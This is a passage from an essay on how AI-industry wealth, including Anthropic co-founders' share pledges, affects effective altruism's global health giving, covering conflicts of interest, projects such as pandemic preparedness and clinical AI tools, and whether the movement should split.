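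The two causes share people as well as money. According to Transformer, GiveWell's co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder. Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about his donations for GiveWell's blog in 2010. In the discussion of *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a GiveWell employee mentions giving mostly to animal welfare and to work on global catastrophic risks.

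Some charities are already preparing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, has secured investment to supply many more phones. The head of another charity that has received GiveWell money writes in the main post that the $1 billion could change who funds organisations like his. He asks readers to discount his optimism because he may benefit.

Critics worry that global health will come to depend on the AI industry, whose dangers are in dispute. Part of the risk is financial. If AI shares crash, malaria programmes that expected AI money will have to cut back, at a time when governments may be cutting back too. Coefficient Giving is also exposed, because its main funders invested early in Anthropic and have moved their stake into a nonprofit. FTX's collapse gave effective altruists more reason than most to avoid relying on one source of money, though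 donations of legitimately earned shares are unlikely to lead to demands for repayment.

The conflict of interest is harder to remove. The L.A. Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the filing that describes the pledges also warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". If strict regulation halved Anthropic's share price, the co-founders' pledges would lose $56 billion in value, which could have saved about 3.7 million people at $15,000 per life. A supporter of global health could come to see AI regulation as a threat to the children she wants to save.

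She should also count what the regulation might prevent. Saving 3.7 million people is equivalent to lowering the chance that everyone dies by about 0.05 percentage points. If regulation reduced the risk by more than that, it would be worth the lost donations, even counting only people alive today and assuming every pledged dollar would have gone to global health. Nobody has promised that all the money would go to global health, so the true break-even point is lower.

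Transformer quotes a prediction that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The prediction concerned AI safety charities, where the risk of donor influence is greatest, because a donor with AI shares may prefer research that helps companies to campaigns that would slow them down. Bednets work equally well whoever funds them, but malaria charities that rely on AI money may keep quiet about AI policy, and some could be drawn into political fights they had no part in. Olson reports that the White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, and that a former White House official attacked Dario Amodei's old GiveWell post for comparing the badness of an adult's death with an infant's.

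In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) makes the more personal criticism that utilitarians can easily convince themselves that whatever benefits them is for the general good. That is a fair warning to an employee who says the best way to help the world is to keep working at Anthropic while the shares rise, but it isn't a reason for a charity to refuse the shares if he gives them away.

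The charge of dependence is therefore strongest when it concerns what people will be willing to say about AI. Charities could reduce the problem by taking gifts early and converting them into cash, and by keeping donors with no ties to the AI industry. GiveWell's tens of thousands of ordinary donors may matter more for this reason, even if their share of the money shrinks.

### Projects that serve both causes

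Sharing a donor doesn't mean sharing a purpose. Some projects promise to do both, as the air filters did in Ruth's parliament.

Pandemic preparedness has the best claim to be a common project. Effective altruists rate biosecurity only a little below global health and AI risk, and people who disagree about the far future can agree that pandemics kill. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID's disruption of malaria services caused about 63,000 extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, so preventing the next pandemic would also protect the children whom Ruth's nets are meant to save.

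Researchers can measure how well some of the tools work. In a 2022 experiment in Britain, lamps that emit far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that appears much safer for people than the usual germicidal kind, cut airborne levels of a test bacterium in a room-sized chamber by 98 per cent. Results in real buildings are less impressive so far. A trial of more conventional ultraviolet devices in four Australian care homes found no clear reduction in respiratory infections in its main comparison, although a secondary analysis suggested about 12 per cent fewer.

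This kind of evidence addresses the complaint that donors to catastrophe prevention can never find out whether anything works, because researchers can count infections in an ordinary winter without waiting for a disaster. Those counts are much weaker evidence about a deliberately engineered virus. A lamp in a London office also does nothing for a village in Guinea, so donors who want a project to serve both causes have to check that it reaches poor people.

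A donor who thinks AI will never threaten humanity can still support pandemic preparedness for other reasons. For donors who do worry about AI, if a terrorist used it to design a disease, preparedness would help, but it would do little about an AI that took control by other means.

Some direct evidence supports **AI tools for health care in poor countries**. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

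But there was no statistically significant difference in how many patients later said they weren't feeling better. Fewer errors should help patients in the long run, but GiveWell would want to know how many lives the tool saves and at what cost. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, and Penda was better equipped than many rural clinics. Larger trials that follow patients' health would be much more useful than another count of errors.

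These tools don't help a donor choose between bednets and AI safety. They may be an excellent way to help poor people, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous or whether AI safety groups can reduce the danger. They could even make a donor keener to speed AI up. An AI company that funds them is doing global health work and shouldn't also get credit for reducing AI risk.

**Research on how AI will affect poor economies** is the least developed of the three. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries and 26 per cent in low-income ones. These effects include making workers more productive, so the figures aren't forecasts of unemployment. Countries with few affected jobs may still lose out, by missing the gains and losing export work to automation abroad.

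An experiment in Kenya suggests that the gains from AI may be uneven even among people who have access to it. Researchers gave small-business owners an AI adviser on their phones and found no clear effect on average. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by 15 per cent or more, while struggling owners did around 8 per cent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

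Some supporters of global health see AI as a concern for rich countries, which is a narrower doubt than the one about extinction. This research gives them a reason to follow AI closely, whatever they think about superintelligence. It could also change what they fund, because a development charity needs to know soon if AI is going to raise the value of schooling or eliminate the jobs that a training programme prepares people for. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, though not specifically in poor countries.

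### Should the movement split?

Common projects are a small part of either cause, and some effective altruists think the two would do better as separate movements. *Proposal*, the forum post written after the FTX collapse, argued that longtermists should leave because the causes need different people and different fundraising. Others have argued that a split would help AI safety, because people who fear for their own lives don't need a philosophy of altruism to support AI safety work. People who only want to give to a good poverty charity may leave the movement when they find out how much of it is about AI.

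The climate movement offers some evidence that people can organise around a cause without sharing a theory of charity. Some of its members fear for themselves, some fear for their grandchildren, and others love forests.

Fear for one's own life is a poor reason to spend a career on AI safety, though it may win votes for the cause. Suppose the risk of everyone dying is 10 per cent, the whole field can remove a tenth of it, and one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. Her work then has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing this, which would save 8,200 of the 8.2 billion people alive today on average. It adds almost nothing to her own safety, and she could protect herself better by driving less. The work makes sense only for someone who cares about other people, which is a good reason for the field to keep recruiting altruists.

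A shared movement also lets people change their minds. Many who now work on AI risk joined through poverty or animal welfare and were sceptical of AI risk at the time. Critics can object that the movement attracts donors with bednets and then steers them elsewhere. Describing all the causes honestly from the start would address much of that complaint without requiring anyone to leave the movement.

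Coefficient Giving already separates the causes partially by running separate funds. Specialists can run each fund by the standards that suit it, while the organisation can still move its own money between them when opportunities change. A fuller split would make most sense for public campaigns and introductory groups, where one cause's reputation can put people off the other. It would make less sense for research that compares causes, since a movement devoted to one cause has little reason to ask whether its members should be working on the other.
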